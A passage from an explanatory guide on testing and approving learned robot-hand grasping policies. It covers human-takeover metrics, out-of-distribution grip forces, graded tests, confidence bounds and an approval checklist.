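For the last item, Yin and colleagues divide the operator's steps in the latest five attempts by the total steps in those attempts. Counting takeovers instead would give a brief tap on the pedal the same weight as a ten-second rescue.

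The share of human control depends on the operator as well as the policy, so it can fall even if the policy hasn't improved. Suppose the fingers come dangerously close to the table 20 times in every 100 attempts. In the first hour, the operator steps in 16 of those 20 times. By the last hour, the operator is tired, or has seen that most close calls end well, and steps in only 4 times. Human control has fallen by about 75%, but the policy hasn't changed. The share can also fall because the robot has stopped attempting the difficult part of the task.

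The log of near misses is a good check because sensor readings don't depend on how used to risk the operator has become. If the operator takes over less but near misses don't fall, they have probably become more tolerant of risk. A second person could also rate clips from early and late in training, in shuffled order. Running a few attempts without help at regular intervals is a more direct test, as long as a failure would do little damage.

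### Testing beyond the demonstrations

Training corrects the policy only in states recorded in demonstrations, through the imitation loss, or in states the robot has visited, through reward. In any other state, the network still outputs a command, but that command was never checked during training.

In the earlier example, a finger pushes like a spring of 500 newtons per metre, and its commanded position is 4 mm inside the ball's surface, so it grips with 2 newtons. If the ball is 1 cm wider, its surface is 5 mm further out on each side, and the same command grips it with 4.5 newtons. If the ball is 1 cm narrower, the finger stops 1 mm short and doesn't touch it. A policy that can't feel or see the difference will squeeze large balls harder and miss small ones, so a test with larger objects should always measure force.

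Peng and colleagues change one thing at a time, such as the object's position or colour, so that they can trace a drop in performance to its cause. A tester should do the same with mass, size, friction and position, and then try combinations. To hold a ball of mass $m$ between the thumb and the opposing fingers, each side has to press with at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. A 100-gram ball with $\mu = 0.5$ needs 0.98 newtons. Doubling the mass or halving the friction raises this to 1.96, and a grip of 2 newtons just holds. With both changes it rises to 3.92, and the ball falls. The policy would pass both separate tests and fail the combined one.

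Results from simple grippers suggest that this is common. Abuelsamen describes a benchmark in which single changes cut success by a third to a half, and all of them together cut it by more than three quarters. Simulation can't replace such tests on hardware. In another case he cites, a policy succeeded at the same task 6 times in 50 in simulation and 47 times in 50 on the real arm. Simulation underestimated success in that case, but overestimated it in ExoStart's light bulb task.

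A graded test finds the edge of the reliable range by moving outwards in small steps. To test ball position, the tester could make ten attempts with the ball inside the area covered by the demonstrations, then ten each at 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm beyond its edge, stopping as soon as the forces approach a limit. If the policy succeeds 10, 10, 9, 5 and 1 times, it seems dependable up to 2 cm and perhaps 4 cm, but ten attempts are too few to approve either distance. The tester should pick one and run new attempts there, because the first ten may have been lucky. With 95% confidence, 29 successes without a failure show a success rate of at least 90%, and 59 show at least 95%. A simple program can then prevent the robot from starting when the camera detects the ball outside the approved area.

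The same procedure works for mass, size and friction. To support a claim about new objects in general, the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts with each. Abuelsamen suggests 20 objects with five attempts each as a first screening, and 93 objects to estimate the average success rate to within ten percentage points.

### A checklist for approving the robot

Counting injury-free attempts can't establish that a robot is safe around people, because ruling out an injury rate above one in a million would take three million attempts without an injury. Fences, force limits and a tested emergency stop have to protect people, and the policy's record can only support approving it for the task itself.

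| Ask for | Do not approve if |
|---|---|
| The exact policy version, hand, objects and range of use | The tester used a different version, hand or range |
| The success rule, dated before the first attempt | Somebody changed it after seeing results |
| Raw counts from attempts without help | They include rescued attempts, or leave out timeouts, drops, limit violations or emergency stops |
| The upper bound on the failure rate, one-sided or two-sided | The bound is higher than the site can tolerate |
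| Successes without damage, as a share of all attempts | Only the success rate is available |
| The highest force in any attempt, including failures | Nobody measured it, or it exceeds what the object or hand can bear |
| The training log of near misses, violations, repairs, resets and human control | Human control fell but near misses did not |
| Results for changed mass, size, friction and position, separately and together | The robot can start work outside the tested range |
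| A measured emergency stop at full speed, with an object in the hand | The arm could reach a person before it stops, or a dropped object could hurt someone |
| A risk assessment of the hand, arm and object together | It relies on the policy to keep people safe |
| A list of changes that require a new test, such as a new camera position, a repaired finger or further training | Nobody is responsible for ordering the test |
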